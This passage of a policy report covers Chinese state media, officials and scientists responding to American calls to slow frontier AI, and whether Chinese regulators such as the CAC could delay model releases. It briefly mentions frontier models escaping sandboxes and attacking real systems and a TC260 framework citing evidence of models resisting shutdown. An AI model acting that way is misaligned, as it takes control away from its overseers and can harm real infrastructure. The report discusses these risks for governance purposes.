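Chinese state media rejected it as well. On 13 September Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's AI. China Daily called the three executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guests, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering".

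The newspapers mostly objected to who would make the rules. China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global. Global Times claimed that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. Neither newspaper is known to have proposed another way to slow development, or to have asked Chinese companies to slow down.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also warned in an article on 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Earlier that month, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a related case in China.

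TC260 released its new governance framework, which covers loss of control more broadly, on the same day that China Daily's editorial appeared. So an official body could publish evidence of models resisting shutdown while state media attacked American proposals to slow down. The framework wasn't a reply to Amodei's appeal, since the committee must have written it well before then.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says on its podcast that she thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Brian Tse of Concordia AI similarly says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

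Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, is more sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears dangerous models. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he put the gap at eight months. He expects China to reject any limit that would make catching up harder, and to break any it accepted.

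McGuire's prediction fits the editorials, but it fits less well with China's new rules for its own AI agents, which place some burdens on domestic developers without any American concession. His view of Chinese motives also supports the policy he recommends, tighter export controls. It is unclear how to test that view while the United States also refuses to slow down, because China has never had to respond to an actual offer of mutual limits.

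### What the scientists said

Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI gave the clearest known response from the head of one of these institutions. On 30 September he published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper the Central Party School uses to educate officials. He argued that nobody should develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, by which he means AI more intelligent than people, until it is guaranteed to be controllable. According to Colville, Zeng pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's difficulties in controlling their agents and warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

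Zeng also urged countries to agree on red lines, and recommended keeping people involved whenever AI improves itself and not putting AI into every part of human life. The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with AI Plus and its 90% target. He was therefore able to question the spirit of a national priority in a party newspaper, although he doesn't seem to have criticised the programme by name.

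Zeng's proposal is narrower than Amodei's. Amodei wanted developers to slow down work on the models they are building now, while Zeng's condition applies to a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. A reader could agree with Zeng's article and still agree with China Daily that the American proposal was self-serving.

The article could still cause trouble for Chinese developers. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, has said the company's goals are superintelligence and self-improving AI. If officials adopted Zeng's condition, Z.ai would have to show that such a system was controllable before building it, and there is no accepted test for that.

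It is unconfirmed whether Zhou Bowen, BAAI's leaders, CAICT's president or CnAISDA's leading figures responded to the American proposals. If they did not, the reason could be caution, indifference or a preference for private advice. Two researchers from Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong discussed AI safety at a public forum that month, but their known remarks concerned benchmarks, robots and self-driving cars.

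Zeng's article shows that at least one state-linked scientist could call for a conditional halt to superintelligence, but not how many colleagues agree with him or whether he could have asked Chinese companies to slow their current models. It contradicts a strict version of the party-goals view, in which scientists can't discuss catastrophic risk with officials, but is consistent with a milder version, in which they avoid naming Chinese companies or opposing the race to catch up.

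### Could any of them delay a release?

None of these institutions is known to have the legal power to block another organisation's model. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI could hold back their own models, but it is unconfirmed whether either has done so for safety reasons. CAICT can withhold a certificate, and the company might lose some customers as a result. A university group or Beijing-AISI could publish a bad result and hope the developer or regulator reacts.

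The CAC is much more powerful because of its mandatory review. In 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August. MERICS adds that the CAC had relaxed part of its original proposal, probably to help Chinese developers compete. The episode is good evidence that the CAC can delay products and that it considers the harm to industry.

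Companies reacted quickly to a more recent binding rule. From 15 July 2026, platforms whose humanlike chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment to the local branch of the CAC. Before the deadline, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the feature that let users create their own chatbot characters, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. ByteDance's platform had hosted more than 8 million of these characters by May 2024. The rules deal with emotional dependency, bad advice and national security, so they don't set a precedent for blocking a model over loss of control.

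Enforcement can also be lax. In November 2022 the CAC required watermarks on AI-generated video. China Media Project (2024) found that some large companies would remove them for paying subscribers, and that the authorities seemed to be tolerating this. A rule on dangerous capabilities could also go unenforced if it threatened a leading developer's revenue.

A research institution's most realistic way to delay a release would be to persuade the CAC. If CAICT found that a new model could break out of a well-secured test environment, it could tell the industry ministry, the ministry could alert the CAC, and the CAC could block the launch. No published case of this kind is known. The planned mandatory standard for agents could make the process more predictable if TC260 includes a test for this ability and requires agents to pass it before release.

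Open-weight models complicate this further, since a developer could publish the weights abroad while its Chinese chatbot waits for approval. Xi endorsed "open source" and openness in his July speech, and two days later Alibaba announced it would release Qwen-3.8 openly. But ASPI argues that the official slogan refers to shared research and technology in general and still allows frontier models to be withheld. China's leaders have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to some AI products, possibly as much to keep technology from competitors as to prevent harm.

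Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. She thinks a major security incident could also change Beijing's position on open weights. Developers can already commission outside safety assessments under Chinese standards, according to The Straits Times, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. If Beijing makes tests for severe risks compulsory, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory would most likely run them. The CAC would probably keep the power to block a release.
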